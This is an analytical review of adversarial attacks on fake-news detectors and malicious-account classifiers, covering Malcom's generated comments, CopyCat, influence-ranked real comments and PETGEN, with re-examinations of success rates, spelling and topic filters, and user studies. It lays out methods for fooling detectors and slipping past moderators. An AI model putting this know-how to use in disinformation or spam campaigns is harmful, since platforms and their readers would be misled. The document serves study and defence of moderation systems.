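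The Gumbel-softmax lets the gradient of this loss pass back through the choice of words. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, start from an exact way to sample a word. If word $j$ has probability $\pi_j$, one can draw a random number $g_j$ from a Gumbel distribution for every word and pick

$$\arg\max_j \left(g_j + \log \pi_j\right)$$

This selects each word with exactly its own probability. All the randomness is now in $g$, which does not depend on the generator's parameters. Only the "pick the largest" step still blocks the gradient, so the Gumbel-softmax replaces it with a weighted mixture.

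Suppose three words have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their random numbers are 0.2, 1.3 and −0.4. Adding each random number to the log of the word's probability gives −0.31, 0.10 and −2.70, so the second word has the largest sum even though the first is more probable. At a temperature of 1, the words get weights of 0.39, 0.58 and 0.04 in the mixture. At a temperature of 0.1, the second word gets 0.98, so the mixture is nearly the same as choosing that word alone. At both temperatures, a slight change in the generator's probabilities slightly changes the weights, so the gradient can pass through.

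Jang and colleagues found that the gradients vary a lot from one sample to the next at low temperatures. High temperatures give steadier gradients, but the mixtures look less like words. The team usually started with a high temperature and gradually lowered it, stopping above zero. Le and colleagues also use Malcom's temperature to trade variety for quality.

The generator's full objective adds the four penalties with equal weight:

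$$L = L_{\text{MLE}} + L_G + \text{MMD}^2 + L_{\text{attack}}$$

The penalties differ in size, so equal weights do not give them equal influence. With a Gaussian kernel, the squared MMD is at most 2, while the attack loss has no upper limit and is largest when the detector confidently assigns the label the attacker does not want. The attack loss can therefore easily outweigh the relevance penalty early in training.

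### The data and the detectors

Le and colleagues used two public datasets with comments from Twitter. GossipCop has 4,792 articles and 116,308 comments. PHEME has 5,476 items about nine breaking news events, with 52,612 comments. PHEME's labels separate rumours from other reports, and rumours can be true, so "fake" has a looser meaning there. Le and colleagues trained the generator and the detectors on 90% of each dataset and tested on the rest, roughly 480 GossipCop articles and 550 PHEME items.

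All five detectors are neural networks that use comments. Two are simple designs that combine the article with its comments. One processes the comments in sequence with a recurrent neural network (RNN), and the other encodes each comment with a convolutional neural network (CNN), which detects short word patterns. TextCNN applies a similar network to the average of all the comments. CSI processes the comments in sequence and normally also uses data on which users took part. Neither dataset includes that data, so Le and colleagues tested CSI\t, a reduced version that uses neither user data nor the article's text. dEFEND learns which parts of the article and which comments to weigh together.

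None of the detectors was very accurate, which makes fooling them less impressive. Accuracy ranged from 65% for CSI\t to 76% for dEFEND on GossipCop, and from 61% to 78% for the same two on PHEME. About 60% of GossipCop articles and 64% of PHEME items are real, so a program that always answered "real" would be about as accurate as the weakest detector.

Information about users might have made CSI harder to attack through comments, but it would also have given attackers something else to manipulate. In *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement*, Wang, Dou and colleagues (2023) attacked detectors that learn from which users share which stories. Their simulated attackers shared posts from accounts they controlled, without writing any text. This works because a false story looks less suspicious when people who mostly share real news have shared it.

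### How often the comments worked

In the main tests, every article is newly published and has no comments, so Malcom's comment is the only one the detector receives. The white-box target is an RNN. In the black-box tests, the surrogate is also an RNN, and the targets are five detectors the generator has not seen.

The simplest baseline, CopyCat, finds an article in the training data that is similar to the target and has the label the attacker wants, then reposts one of that article's comments at random. The table gives the reported success rates, averaged over three runs, for attacks where the desired label is "real".

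| Detector | GossipCop, no attack | GossipCop, CopyCat | GossipCop, Malcom | PHEME, no attack | PHEME, CopyCat | PHEME, Malcom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN (white-box) | 41.6% | 49.7% | 98.1% | 53.3% | 78.4% | 96.6% |
| RNN (black-box) | 50.9% | 68.9% | 96.3% | 51.4% | 78.3% | 89.3% |
| CNN | 49.9% | 68.8% | 94.1% | 49.8% | 76.6% | 89.3% |
| CSI\t | 51.6% | 67.0% | 91.1% | 60.6% | 82.1% | 88.8% |
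| TextCNN | 54.8% | 77.4% | 87.6% | 53.7% | 71.6% | 88.9% |
| dEFEND | 65.2% | 80.2% | 91.2% | 54.3% | 64.4% | 76.0% |

The reported success rate is about half even without an attack. This makes sense only if the rate counts every article that the detector labels real, including those it would have labelled real anyway. The usual attack success rate counts only answers that change from right to wrong. Koren, Underwood and colleagues used that definition when they retested Malcom in 2024 in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fake News Detectors to Adversarial Attacks*.

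On this reading, the table still gives a minimum for how many labels changed. Without an attack, the white-box RNN labeled 58.4% of GossipCop articles as something other than real. With Malcom's comments, that share fell to 1.9%. At least 97% of those articles therefore had their label changed to real, so the attack was almost as effective as the original figure suggests.

The difference is much larger for dEFEND on PHEME. The group shrank from 45.7% of articles to 24.0%, so the comments changed at least 47% of the labels they needed to change. The true share may be higher if some articles moved into the group, but the reported 76.0% is a poor estimate of it.

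Averaged over the five black-box detectors and both datasets, the rate is 54.2% without an attack, 73.5% with CopyCat and 89.3% with Malcom. CopyCat, which reposts a real comment, achieves more than half of Malcom's gain. Comments under real stories apparently contain cues that these detectors associate with the label even when the comments appear under another story.

The edit-based attacks and the trigger method, which each altered CopyCat's comment, did better than CopyCat but worse than Malcom. In the black-box tests, HotFlip averaged 82.0%, TextBugger 79.2% and universal triggers 77.1%. The triggers had averaged 94.0% in the white-box tests, so they seem to have depended heavily on quirks of the RNN used to find them.

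The comparison somewhat favours Malcom because it could write a whole comment, while HotFlip and TextBugger could change only one word and the triggers could use only 30 words typical of the article's topic. The starting text also mattered. These rival methods averaged 75% when Le and colleagues gave them the article's title to edit, 78% with an existing comment from the article, and 89% with a comment chosen by CopyCat.

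Koren and colleagues found that attacks also work better on articles without comments, which they expected because the detectors are less accurate without them. In a separate white-box test on GossipCop, Le and colleagues gave the detector up to 20 existing comments. Malcom kept its success rate at 80% or more when it added two comments for every five already there. An article with 20 comments would therefore need eight malicious ones, which is still feasible for someone with several accounts but easier to notice. The trigger method needed one malicious comment for every existing comment to do as well.

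Penn State's news release *Tricking fake news detectors with malicious user comments* reports that Malcom fooled five leading detectors more than 93% of the time. In the detailed results, however, success rates above 96% come mostly from attacks on the white-box RNN. The average success rate against the five black-box detectors is 89.3%, which includes articles they would have labelled real without any attack.

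### What each part contributes

Le and colleagues also tested Malcom with parts removed. The "style module" in these tests includes both the discriminator and the MMD penalty, so the results don't show the effect of each one separately. The table shows the white-box results on GossipCop. Quality is a BLEU score against human comments from the test set, so higher is better here.

| Version | Quality | Topic relevance | Success rate |
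|---|---|---|---|
| Neither module | 0.645 | 0.727 | 39.2% |
| Style module only | 0.741 | 0.769 | 43.4% |
| Attack module only | 0.740 | 0.659 | 98.6% |
| Full Malcom | 0.759 | 0.730 | 98.1% |

Malcom's effect on the detector comes almost entirely from its attack module. Without the module, the success rate is 43.4%, about the same as the 41.6% with no comment at all. A comment therefore has to contain something the generator learned from the detector's gradients to change the label, and being machine-written isn't enough.

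The relevance scores support the idea that pre-training and selection connect comments to their articles. Without the style and attack modules, Malcom already scores 0.727, almost as high as the full system's 0.730. Adding only the attack module lowers relevance to 0.659, and the style module mainly makes up for that loss.

The evidence on writing quality is weaker. Le and colleagues write that the style module improves quality by a large margin, and on PHEME it raises the BLEU score from 0.517 to 0.776. On GossipCop it raises the score only from 0.740 to 0.759. The attack module alone also raises the GossipCop score, from 0.645 to 0.740, although the attack loss doesn't reward good writing. BLEU probably rewards the narrower vocabulary that the attack produces. Le and colleagues similarly explain that real comments score lower than Malcom's because people use more varied words, which match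 the reference comments less often.

A sample from an unfinished training run, which Le and colleagues published with the code, shows what the style module has to prevent. The generator's comment on a police warning to stay away from Canada's Parliament Hill repeats the word "goodness" in almost every position, yet it changes the detector's label from real to fake. Le and colleagues note that the results improve once training converges. But the example shows that a comment does not have to be readable to change this detector's label, so readability helps the attacker only if a person or program checks the comments first.

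The style module makes the attack slightly weaker. The average black-box success rate is 89.3% with the module and 92.4% without it. The largest drop is for dEFEND on PHEME, from 86.5% without the module to 76.0% with it. An attacker would accept that loss if the cruder comments written without the module were likely to be removed, so Le and colleagues tested the comments against both an input filter and human readers.

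The PHEME results cannot show what the attack module adds to a generator that already has the style module, because the numbers in the published table's row for that generator are probably in the wrong columns. The row lists a relevance score of 1.431, on a scale that should end at 1. The version with neither module had a success rate of 51.9% on PHEME, close to the 53.3% without an attack, which agrees with the GossipCop result.

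### Making real news look fake

To make the detector label a real article as fake instead, an attacker only needs to set the target label $L^*$ to 1. The loss then becomes $-\log f$, which falls as the detector becomes more confident that the article is fake.

Le and colleagues report white-box success rates of about 92% on GossipCop and 95% on PHEME for this attack. They don't give the rates without an attack, but the detector has only two labels, so if the test articles are the same as before, the earlier results imply that the RNN already labelled 58.4% of GossipCop articles and 46.7% of PHEME items fake. Malcom would then have changed at least 81% of the remaining labels on GossipCop and at least 91% on PHEME. So the attack is strong in both directions, at least when the attacker has the detector's parameters.

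The two directions suit different attackers. Someone who spreads a false story usually controls its text and could rewrite it to avoid detection, but someone who wants to discredit a newspaper's accurate report can only add comments. If a platform shows a warning on every story its detector labels fake, the newspaper's report would get a warning because of a stranger's comment.

### What the surrogate shares with its targets

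The surrogate shares training data with its targets, and Le and colleagues also use the same program, the Universal Sentence Encoder, to convert article texts into numbers for every detector that uses those texts. If a word appears mostly in comments under real GossipCop stories, all the detectors can learn to treat it as a sign of real news, and the generator can learn to exploit it. CopyCat's results suggest that such shared cues are common.

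The tests therefore show that Malcom's comments transfer between network designs, but not that they would transfer to a detector trained on other data. Le and colleagues also leave open whether comments learned from one subject, such as political news, would work on another, such as health. Koren and colleagues likewise assumed that the attacker had the datasets when they used surrogates, so their later tests do not settle the matter.

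One way to find out would be to train the surrogate on GossipCop and attack a detector trained on a different collection of celebrity news. If the success rate stayed near 90%, the comments would be exploiting something general about how people respond to real and false stories. If it fell sharply, they would depend mostly on quirks of one dataset, and a platform could protect itself considerably by keeping its training data private. Le and colleagues recommend that platforms build their own private datasets, but their experiments do not measure how much this would help.

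## Malcom's comments against filters, readers and real comments

Le and colleagues tested whether Malcom's comments would get past an automatic filter and whether people could recognise them. Other researchers later asked whether an attacker needs generated text at all, since websites are full of real comments to copy.

### A filter for spelling and topic

The filter checks spelling with ScRNN (semi-character recurrent neural network), the word recogniser that Pruthi and colleagues used against misspellings. ScRNN represents a word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters in between, so "foloish" has the same representation as "foolish". It processes a sentence word by word and predicts each intended word from its context. Le and colleagues used it to count the suspicious words in each comment, presumably the words ScRNN would change.

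The filter removes a comment only if it contains at least two suspicious words. HotFlip and TextBugger changed only one word per comment in these tests, so their comments should pass if no other word is suspicious. TextBugger's "ga ve" might still fail, because splitting "gave" produces two strings that are not words.

The filter also compares topics, using the LDA similarity between a comment and the article. Le and colleagues average this score over models with different numbers of topics, and the article's own title sets the standard. The filter removes a comment $c$ on an article $x$ with title $h$ if

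$$m(c) > 1 \quad \text{or} \quad s(c, x) < s(h, x) - 0.05$$

where $m$ is the number of suspicious words and $s$ is the topic similarity.

In the earlier example, the article is 70% politics, 20% crime and 10% celebrity news. If its title is 80% politics, 15% crime and 5% celebrity news, the title scores 0.99, and the filter removes any comment that scores below 0.94. It keeps the comment that scored 0.98 and removes the one that scored 0.28. It would also remove a comment that is 50% politics, 40% crime and 10% celebrity news, which scores 0.92, even though politics is the main topic of both the comment and the article.

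The rule makes sense only if a high score means that a comment is relevant, but the printed formula contradicts this. When Le and colleagues put universal triggers, which are topic words, in front of CopyCat's comments, the average score on GossipCop rose from 0.585 to 0.725. This supports the rule, because adding topic words should increase similarity.

On PHEME, the title replaces the article text, so the filter may have compared each title with itself. That would give a perfect score of 1 and a cut-off of 0.95. Malcom's comments average 0.812, so at least 14% of them would fall below that cut-off, and most would if their scores are close to the average.

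### What the filter did to each attack

Le and colleagues report that Malcom had the highest success rate of any attack under the filter on both datasets. Their figures for the other attacks are hard to interpret. They write that HotFlip and TextBugger dropped "around ↓66% and ↓68%", and that Malcom without its style module "decreases to only 0.64%" from a nearly perfect rate. Le repeats the sentence unchanged in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022), a doctoral dissertation with a chapter on Malcom.

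A success rate of 0.64% is impossible if success means the same thing here as in the other tests. When the filter removes the only comment, the detector still classifies the article, and the white-box RNN labels 41.6% of GossipCop articles and 53.3% of PHEME articles real without any comment. Even if the filter removed every comment, the success rate would therefore stay at about those levels.

The "0.64%" is probably a proportion with a stray percent sign, meaning 64%, since the paper's tables print 0.981 under the heading "Atk%" to mean 98.1%. The other two figures also make more sense as final levels than as drops. TextBugger's success rate on GossipCop was 74.9% before filtering, so a fall of 68 percentage points would leave 7%, and a fall of 68% would leave 24%. Both are far below the detector's 41.6% with no comment.

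On this reading, it is possible to estimate how many comments the filter removed. If $a$ is the success rate without the filter, $b$ the rate with no comment and $r$ the share of comments removed, the filtered rate is

$$(1 - r)\,a + r\,b$$

For Malcom without its style module, $a$ is 98.6% on GossipCop. A filtered rate of 64% then means the filter removed about 61% of the comments. The same calculation for PHEME gives 77%. These estimates assume the removed comments were about as effective as the rest.

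Le and colleagues may instead have counted every removed comment as a failed attack in this one test. If so, the 0.64% could be literal, and the filter would have stopped almost every comment written without the style module. The style module helps against a filter on either reading, but by very different amounts.

The filter also removed many real comments. ScRNN alone rejected about a third of the real comments that CopyCat selected, which was more than it rejected of Malcom's. Le and colleagues attribute this to the messiness of social media comments, some of which is deliberate. They give "demokRATs" and "dirrrty" as examples of spellings that carry their own meaning. If CopyCat's selections are typical, a platform that deleted everything the filter rejected would lose about a third of its users' comments for spelling alone. It could avoid this by leaving the comments on the page and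 withholding them only from the detector, but the detector would then have less evidence.

### Does the topic test favour Malcom?

Malcom selects its comments by topic similarity, which is also part of what the filter checks, so testing them against the filter is partly circular.

An attacker who knows how a filter works would certainly do this, and a defence that fails against such an attacker is weak, so the result is still a fair warning to platforms. It is less useful for comparing attacks, because the other methods had no chance to do the same. If CopyCat drew ten comments and kept the most relevant, its score would rise and the filter would remove fewer of its comments.

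Bad writing can also score well because LDA ignores word order. "Edit season edit her dad gave her a great smile" has the same topics as the same words shuffled. Universal triggers reached 0.725 on GossipCop by pasting in topic words, close to Malcom's 0.730, although the resulting text makes little sense as a comment on the article.

A better test would choose comments with one measure of relevance and filter them with another. Le and colleagues could have used the Universal Sentence Encoder for one of these, since they already used it to represent articles. Human ratings of whether each comment fits its article would be better still, since in their user study they asked participants only whether a person or a machine had written it.

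### Could readers recognise the comments?

For that study, Le and colleagues recruited over 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They used comments on 187 PHEME articles that were not in the training data. They accepted only workers whose earlier tasks had a 95% approval rate, and discarded answers that took less than 30 seconds. The table shows the results for the three tasks.

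| Task | Correct | Responses | z-score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a Malcom comment as machine-written | 60.87% | 46 | 1.49 | 0.068 |
| Recognise a human comment as human-written | 58.18% | 56 | 1.22 | 0.111 |
| Pick the machine-written comment from a pair | 54.16% | 120 | 0.91 | 0.181 |

The p-value is the probability of doing at least this well by guessing. None of the p-values is below the usual threshold of 0.05, and Le and colleagues conclude that it is very hard to tell Malcom's comments from human ones.

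However, a result above the threshold does not show that readers were guessing. The z-score measures how far the accuracy $\hat{p}$ is from 50%, relative to the variation one would expect from chance, and it depends on the number of responses $n$:

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - 0.5}{\sqrt{0.25 / n}}$$

With 61% correct and 46 responses, this gives about 1.5. With the same accuracy and 200 responses, it gives 3.1 and a p-value of about 0.001, which would have been strong evidence that readers could recognise Malcom's comments.

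With only 46 responses, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from about 47% to 75%. If the true accuracy were 61%, a study of this size would fail to distinguish it from chance more than half the time.

Combining the first two tasks changes the result. The percentages imply 28 correct answers out of 46 on the first task and 32 out of 55 on the second (one fewer response than the table lists). The total is 60 out of 101, with a z-score of 1.9 and a p-value of about 0.03. The combined figure is also fairer, because someone who calls every comment machine-written scores 100% on the first task and zero on the second. Readers called 61% of Malcom's comments machine-written, but only 42% of the human ones. The calculation was not planned in advance, and it treats all answers as independent, which may not hold if some workers answered several times. The result should therefore count as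 a hint that readers could sometimes tell Malcom's comments from human ones.

The paired comparison suggests the opposite. Readers chose correctly only 54% of the time, even though seeing a human comment beside the generated one should have helped. They can probably recognise Malcom's comments slightly better than chance. To show that they effectively cannot, researchers would have to decide in advance how small an advantage over chance counts as negligible. For example, ruling out an accuracy above 55% would take about 620 responses if readers were guessing.

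Le and colleagues also argue that moderators with 60% accuracy would not stop the attack, because Malcom could still succeed over 80% of the time with the remaining 40% of its comments. The 80% comes from their test on GossipCop articles that already had comments, in which Malcom needed two comments for every five existing ones. To have that many left after moderation, an attacker would have to post as many comments as the article already has.

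Moderation would do more against a single comment on a new article. If moderators removed 61% of such comments on PHEME, the white-box success rate would fall from 96.6% to about 70%. It would stay that high partly because the detector labels 53.3% of those articles real even without the added comment. But if the moderators judged human comments as the study's readers did, they would also remove 42% of the human comments.

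### Detecting generated comments automatically

Le and colleagues then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to distinguish Malcom's comments from the human ones that CopyCat had retrieved. They described each comment with 91 numbers using LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a dictionary that sorts words into psychological and grammatical categories. The random forest's accuracy was 68%, give or take 10 percentage points.

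They estimate that such a detector would remove about 70% of Malcom's comments and 30% of human ones. If an article had ten comments of each kind, three of Malcom's and seven human ones would remain. They conclude that this would limit Malcom's success rate to around 80%, which is little protection in return for losing 30% of human comments.

Koren and colleagues (2024) report a much higher figure, saying that a detector can identify synthetic comments with 99% accuracy. They don't describe the detector or the comments they tested it on, so the reason for the gap is uncertain. One plausible explanation is that LIWC discards most of the useful information by counting categories of words. A neural network trained on the full text could learn which words and phrases Malcom overuses, and Malcom's narrow vocabulary would make that easier. The 68% comes from one simple detector, and a better one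 could probably score much higher.

Even a detector with 99% accuracy can raise mostly false alarms when malicious comments are rare. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 comments are malicious, and the detector is right 99% of the time on both kinds. It catches 99 malicious comments but also flags 999 innocent ones, so only 9% of its alarms are correct. With 68% accuracy, it would catch 68 and flag nearly 32,000 innocent ones.

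Newer work on comments written by large language models faces the same problem. *XDAC* (Go, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector for machine-written Korean news comments that reached an F1 score of 98.5%. Of 5.24 million comments posted on the news platform Naver between January 2023 and August 2024, it flagged 27,029 as potentially machine-written. That is about 0.5%, so a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% could account for all of them.

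Go and colleagues found that the generated comments tended to have formal structures and stock expressions such as "it seems", and lacked informal touches such as repeated letters and the Korean equivalent of "LOL". A spelling filter would flag much of that informality. A platform that combined a spelling filter with a filter for unusually tidy writing would therefore remove comments of both kinds from innocent users.

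### Choosing real comments by their influence

An attacker can avoid machine-text detectors entirely by copying something that a person wrote. CopyCat does this, but it picks a comment at random, regardless of how strongly it affects the fake news detector. An early abstract, *Adversarial Analysis of Fake News Detectors* (2022), describes a way to choose better comments, aiming to match Malcom's results with less computation. Its preliminary results against dEFEND were better than CopyCat's in most cases.

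Koren and colleagues developed the same idea in 2024, and Koren and colleagues published a journal version in 2025. They first measure the influence of each comment $c$ on its own article $a$:

$$I(c, a) = f(a, \{c\}) - f(a, \varnothing)$$

Here $f$ is the detector's confidence that the article is fake, first with that comment alone and then with no comments. If a comment lowers the confidence from 0.60 to 0.35, its influence is −0.25.

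To make a fake article look real, the attack selects comments with negative influence from real articles. An optional threshold keeps only the most influential ones. To make a real article look fake, the attack selects comments with positive influence from fake articles. In both cases, it then adds one of the selected comments to the target article.

They choose either topic-specific or generic comments. Topic-specific comments resemble the target article in subject. Generic comments have little to do with even the article they came from, so they might fit almost any article. An example would be "I knew this would happen."

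Both versions depend on a comment having a similar effect when it moves to another article, as CopyCat's comments often seem to.

Measuring influence takes one query for each comment and one for each article without comments, or about 121,000 queries for a collection as large as Le and colleagues' version of GossipCop. The attacker has to do this only once, because the same list of influential comments can serve for many targets. An attacker with a surrogate detector doesn't need to query the real one at all.

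Koren and colleagues tested the attack on GossipCop and on PolitiFact, a smaller collection that Le and colleagues had left out because it was less varied. They targeted dEFEND, TextCNN and RoBERTa, a general-purpose language model related to BERT. They report that their attacks matched or beat CopyCat and Malcom in nearly all cases. The same was true when they chose the comments with a surrogate model (RoBERTa, TextCNN or an RNN).

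TextCNN, the least accurate detector at 69%, was easier to fool. RoBERTa and dEFEND both had accuracies above 80%, but dEFEND resisted the attacks better. Koren and colleagues attribute this to dEFEND being designed specifically for fake news. Topic-specific comments were particularly good at making fake articles look real.

The 2024 paper gives no success rates for these comparisons, so "match or outperform" could mean anything from a tie to a large lead. Part of the advantage over CopyCat may come from extra attempts. Koren and colleagues select several candidate comments for each article, partly to raise the chance of success, while CopyCat selects one. If each comment had a 20% chance of working and the attacker could try five separately, at least one would work 67% of the time, even if influence scores played no part in choosing them. Giving CopyCat the same number of attempts would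 show how much the influence scores contribute.

Still, the result makes Malcom's elaborate training look less necessary. If an attacker can do about as well by searching through existing comments, the weakness is mainly in how the detectors use comments, and generating fluent text is only one way to exploit it.

### What a machine-text filter misses

A filter that looks only for machine-written text will correctly pass these copied comments, because people wrote them. The spelling and topic filter would not be much of an obstacle either. ScRNN accepts about two thirds of real comments, and topic-specific ones should often pass the topic check. Generic comments are more likely to fail that check, but many harmless comments from ordinary readers would fail it too.

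A filter could search for duplicates, since the attacker reposts existing text. This should work well for long or distinctive comments but badly for short generic ones, because many people independently write the same few words.

Detecting machine-written text can still make some attacks harder. In *A New Attack Surface*, Ahmed and Spezzano (2026) returned to generated comments after Spezzano's earlier work with Koren on real ones. They found influential words with SHAP, which estimates how much each word contributes to a classifier's output, and had a large language model write comments containing them. They report higher success rates than Malcom, CopyCat and retrieved comments achieved against the same three detectors. A platform that could reliably recognise machine-written text would force the attacker back to copying real comments. But it would also penalise people who write sincere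 comments and use a language model to correct their grammar.

Le and colleagues suggest checking the people who post, by requiring verified identities or searching for fake accounts. These checks apply equally to copied and generated comments, but they are less useful against someone who posts a single comment from an established account.

Platforms could also use the influence score defensively. Before accepting a label, a platform could run its detector with and without each comment and set aside any comment that moves the score by more than a set limit. An article with 20 comments would need 21 runs, and nobody would have to decide who or what wrote the comments. The platform would have to choose the limit carefully, because an honest comment can also be strong evidence that a story is false. An attacker could also stay under the limit by spreading the effect over several comments. If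 the limit were 0.10, four comments that each lowered the score by 0.08 could together take an article from 0.70 to 0.38, changing its label from fake to real.

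## PETGEN: writing a user's next post

Platforms classify accounts as well as articles, to find fake reviewers, spammers and vandals. In *PETGEN* (2021), He, Ahamad and Kumar attacked classifiers that take an account's posts in order and label the account malicious or benign. Their generator writes one new post to add to the end of the sequence, and the attack succeeds if the classifier then mislabels an account it had labeled correctly.

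PETGEN stands for Personalized Text Generation. A comment on a news story only has to suit the story, but a new restaurant review should also agree with what the user has written about similar places and follow on from their latest reviews. He et al. argue that a platform could otherwise flag the post as out of character. They did not test PETGEN against this or any other input filter.

### Summarising the user's history

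Every post has a context, a text about the post's subject. For a Yelp review, the context is benign users' reviews of the same restaurant, and for a Wikipedia edit, it is the article's opening paragraph. The target context describes the subject of the new post.

PETGEN gives more weight to earlier posts on similar subjects. It uses LDA to find the topics of each context, and calculates the cosine similarity $a_t$ between the target context and the context of post $t$. A softmax turns these similarities into weights that add up to 1, and the weights produce a summary $h$ of the history:

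$$w_t = \frac{\exp(a_t)}{\sum_j \exp(a_j)}, \qquad h = \sum_t w_t\, e_t$$

Here $e_t$ is a list of numbers that represents post $t$. Before choosing each word, the generator combines $h$ with the embedding of the previous word, so the history can influence every word.

Suppose Ana and Ben are each about to review a sushi bar. Both have reviewed another Japanese restaurant, with a similarity of 0.9, and a steakhouse, with a similarity of 0.1. The softmax gives the two reviews weights of 0.69 and 0.31. Suppose one number in $e_t$ records the tone of a review, with 1 for praise and −1 for complaint. Ana praised the Japanese restaurant and complained about the steakhouse, so the tone in her summary is 0.69 − 0.31 = 0.38. Ben did the opposite, so his is −0.38. With equal weights, both would be zero, and this number would not show the generator which of them likes Japanese food.

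The softmax favors similar posts only weakly, turning a nine-to-one ratio of similarities into a ratio of weights of about two to one. Since the similarities lie between 0 and 1, no post can have more than 2.7 times the weight of another. In a history of 20 posts, one with a similarity of 0.9 among 19 with 0.1 gets only 10.5% of the weight, compared with 5% if all were equal. Multiplying the similarities by a constant greater than 1 before the softmax would increase the differences in weight.

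In the published equations, the target context affects the generator only through these weights, so if Ana had never reviewed anything like a sushi bar, her summary would contain little about sushi. When He and colleagues added the weighting to a basic generator, the similarity between the new post and the user's earlier posts on related subjects rose from 0.187 to 0.451 on Yelp, but only from 0.247 to 0.276 on Wikipedia.

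### Four training tasks

The generator first learns to predict each user's real last post from their earlier posts. PETGEN then trains it on four tasks in turn, repeating the cycle until the results stabilize.

The style task uses the same relativistic GAN loss as Malcom, but pairs each generated post with a real post by the same user. This pairing is meant to teach the generator that user's style, but the discriminator scores each post without being given its author. Suppose Ana writes in lower case with many exclamation marks, while Ben writes full sentences. If the generator gave Ana a post in Ben's style and Ben one in Ana's, both would look like real Yelp reviews, so the discriminator could score them as highly as posts in the right styles.

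The context task and the recent-post task both use maximum mean discrepancy. The first compares the generated posts with the target contexts, and the second compares them with each user's last three posts. As in Malcom, both tasks compare whole collections, so exchanging Ana's and Ben's posts would not change the discrepancy.

The attack task uses the same loss as Malcom's, except that the target label is always the opposite of the account's true one.

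None of the four tasks tests whether a post suits the individual user. The generator can learn this only from the summary of the user's history and the first training stage. Malcom keeps the loss for predicting real text in its final objective, but PETGEN drops it after the first stage, so later training could weaken what the generator has learned about individual users.

### The accounts and the classifiers

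The Yelp data cover 3,940 users with 35,123 reviews, and the Wikipedia data cover 794 users with 11,547 edits. About half the users in each set are malicious. He and colleagues left out users with fewer than five posts and used at most the 20 latest posts from each account. The median user has nine posts on Yelp and 15 on Wikipedia.

Wikipedia's administrators identified the vandals, but the Yelp labels come from Yelp's filter for suspicious reviews. Stony Brook University, which distributes a collection of Yelp reviews of New York restaurants, counts anyone with at least one filtered review as a spammer. It calls the labels "near" ground truth because the filter makes mistakes, and a classifier trained on them partly learns to imitate that filter.

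One target is a hierarchical recurrent neural network (HRNN), which turns each post into a vector and then combines these into a single vector for the user. The other is part of TIES, a system Facebook uses to find fake accounts. The full system also uses connections between accounts, but the Yelp and Wikipedia data don't include them, so He and colleagues attacked only the part that processes a sequence.

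Both classifiers are weak. Before the attack, HRNN had F1 scores of 0.601 on Wikipedia and 0.636 on Yelp, and TIES had 0.617 and 0.686. Labelling every account malicious would score 0.667 on Wikipedia and 0.656 on Yelp, so only TIES on Yelp does better. That strategy scores well because F1 gives no credit for correctly labelling benign accounts. But in a later test by the same researchers, TIES found 68.7% of Yelp's malicious users, and 68.0% of the users it flagged were malicious. This implies that it labelled about 69% of accounts correctly, when guessing would get half right.

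### How often one post changed the label

The table gives attack success rates under the usual definition. CopyCat here reposts one of the earlier posts on a similar subject.

| Classifier and data | CopyCat, white-box | Malcom, white-box | PETGEN, white-box | Malcom, black-box | PETGEN, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRNN, Wikipedia | 21.3% | 25.5% | 27.0% | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| HRNN, Yelp | 8.0% | 18.0% | 21.2% | 17.5% | 22.3% |
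| TIES, Wikipedia | 16.3% | 18.0% | 24.0% | 19.9% | 33.0% |
| TIES, Yelp | 11.5% | 21.8% | 35.8% | 15.4% | 19.7% |

PETGEN has the highest rate in every row and leads most clearly in the white-box attack on TIES with Yelp data. On Wikipedia, much of the effect seems to come from adding any post, since a basic generator with no attack training changed 26.5% of the labels, about as many as the full system.

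For the black-box tests, He and colleagues trained a surrogate HRNN on the target's outputs, so the attacker must be able to query the target. PETGEN's rate against TIES on Yelp falls from 35.8% in the white-box test to 19.7% in the black-box test, but its black-box rate is higher in two of the four rows, although He and colleagues write that black-box attacks are harder.

Chance may explain some of this. CopyCat does not use the classifier to choose a post, so it should do equally well in both settings. But on the Wikipedia data, TIES's F1 score after CopyCat's attack is 0.513 in the white-box results and 0.615 in the black-box results. CopyCat's Yelp scores differ by less than 0.01, so the Yelp results look more reliable.

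### Why Malcom did better on news articles

Malcom changed at least 97% of the labels it needed to change in its white-box test on GossipCop, but only 18.0% to 25.5% here. This task must therefore be harder, whichever generator writes the text.

One likely reason is the amount of other evidence the classifier has. Malcom's comment was the only one under the article in its main tests, whereas PETGEN adds a single post to an account that typically has nine or 15.

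PETGEN must also make malicious accounts look benign and benign accounts look malicious, whereas Le and colleagues trained Malcom to produce one chosen label. In the published equations, the generator does not receive the account's true label, so it has to infer from the history which label to aim for. If it learned only to make accounts look malicious, it could fool the classifier about every benign account and still succeed on only about half of all accounts.

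Real attackers know whether their own accounts are malicious, so a spammer could train a generator only to make accounts look benign, and might do better than these figures suggest. But the success rate also includes benign accounts that PETGEN made look malicious, which is little use to anyone who can post only from their own account. He and colleagues do not report the two directions separately.

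### What realism costs the attacker

He and colleagues also trained versions of the generator on one task at a time. On Yelp, the version trained only to attack TIES succeeded 45.3% of the time, compared with 35.8% for the full system. Adding the other requirements thus lowered the success rate by 9.5 percentage points, or about a fifth. The drop was similar for HRNN on Yelp, from 29.5% to 21.2%. On Wikipedia it was at most one point, but the attack training had added little there to begin with.

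In return, the posts generated to attack TIES on Yelp fitted their users better. Their similarity to the user's earlier posts on related subjects rose from 0.250 to 0.398, and to the user's recent posts from 0.357 to 0.397. Their similarity to the target context rose from 0.476 to 0.519, and their BLEU score, which measures writing quality, rose from 0.843 to 0.870.

For someone trying to hide a malicious account, the real cost may have been close to zero. The classifier's F1 score after the attack was 0.499 for the attack-only version and 0.501 for the full system. If $TP$ is the number of malicious accounts the classifier catches and $E$ is its total number of errors, then

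$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + E}$$

The attack-only version turned more correct labels into errors. If $E$ rises and F1 stays the same, $TP$ must rise too, so the classifier correctly labeled more malicious accounts. The attack's extra successes would then be benign accounts that the classifier now labeled malicious. This assumes that the attack-only version did not also correct many more of the classifier's original mistakes.

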